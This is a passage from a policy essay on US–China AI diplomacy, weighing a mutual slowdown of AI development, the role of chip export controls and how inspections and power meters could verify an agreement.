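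These figures give every month of progress equal value. If AI greatly accelerates research, a month and a half could matter much more. When ability doubles every four months, a month and a half of progress multiplies ability by 1.3, but when it doubles every month, the multiple is 2.8. The risk of being cheated therefore grows when a speed limit would be most useful, so the allowed slowdown should depend on how quickly each side can detect a breach.

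In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether a lead is worth so much. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He argues that a better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but they don't show that a lead of several years would be harmless.

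China has the opposite objection, that an equal slowdown in AI would mainly preserve the American lead. The missile freeze, by contrast, let each side keep an advantage, since the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads. China would therefore need another reason to sign. A shared fear of losing control of AI might be enough. Otherwise the United States would probably have to offer something China wants, most obviously chips.

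### Cooperation and export controls

In November, Amodei called for the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". From an American point of view, the two aims support each other. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power is what limits Chinese laboratories, so chip controls lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead makes it safer to slow down.

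The same controls look to Beijing like a reason to distrust the offer. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met, and Xi called for cooperation on AI safety.

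The two governments seem able to keep modest cooperation separate from their dispute over chips. An incident channel wouldn't require either side to give up computing power. A limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder to separate from the dispute, because chips largely determine that pace. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept another limit on its progress while the restrictions on its access to chips remain in force.

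Export controls also affect how well a later agreement could work. They give the United States records of where some advanced chips go, which inspectors could use. But if the controls push China to make more of its own chips, as Chinese commentators predict, outsiders will know less about how many it has. The United States could offer to license more chips for Chinese data centres that accept meters and inspectors. This would reduce the US lead and wouldn't cover data centres that China didn't declare, so it makes sense only if Washington values the inspections more than the lead it gives up.

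Both governments could prepare for verification before deciding on any such bargain. Mark Beall told Congress that a deal on superintelligence might be possible with appropriate verification (Beall 2025). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. American and Soviet scientists first measured each other's nuclear explosions 14 years after their governments agreed on a limit. American and Chinese engineers could start testing power meters and comparing evaluation methods now, without waiting for their governments to agree on a limit.
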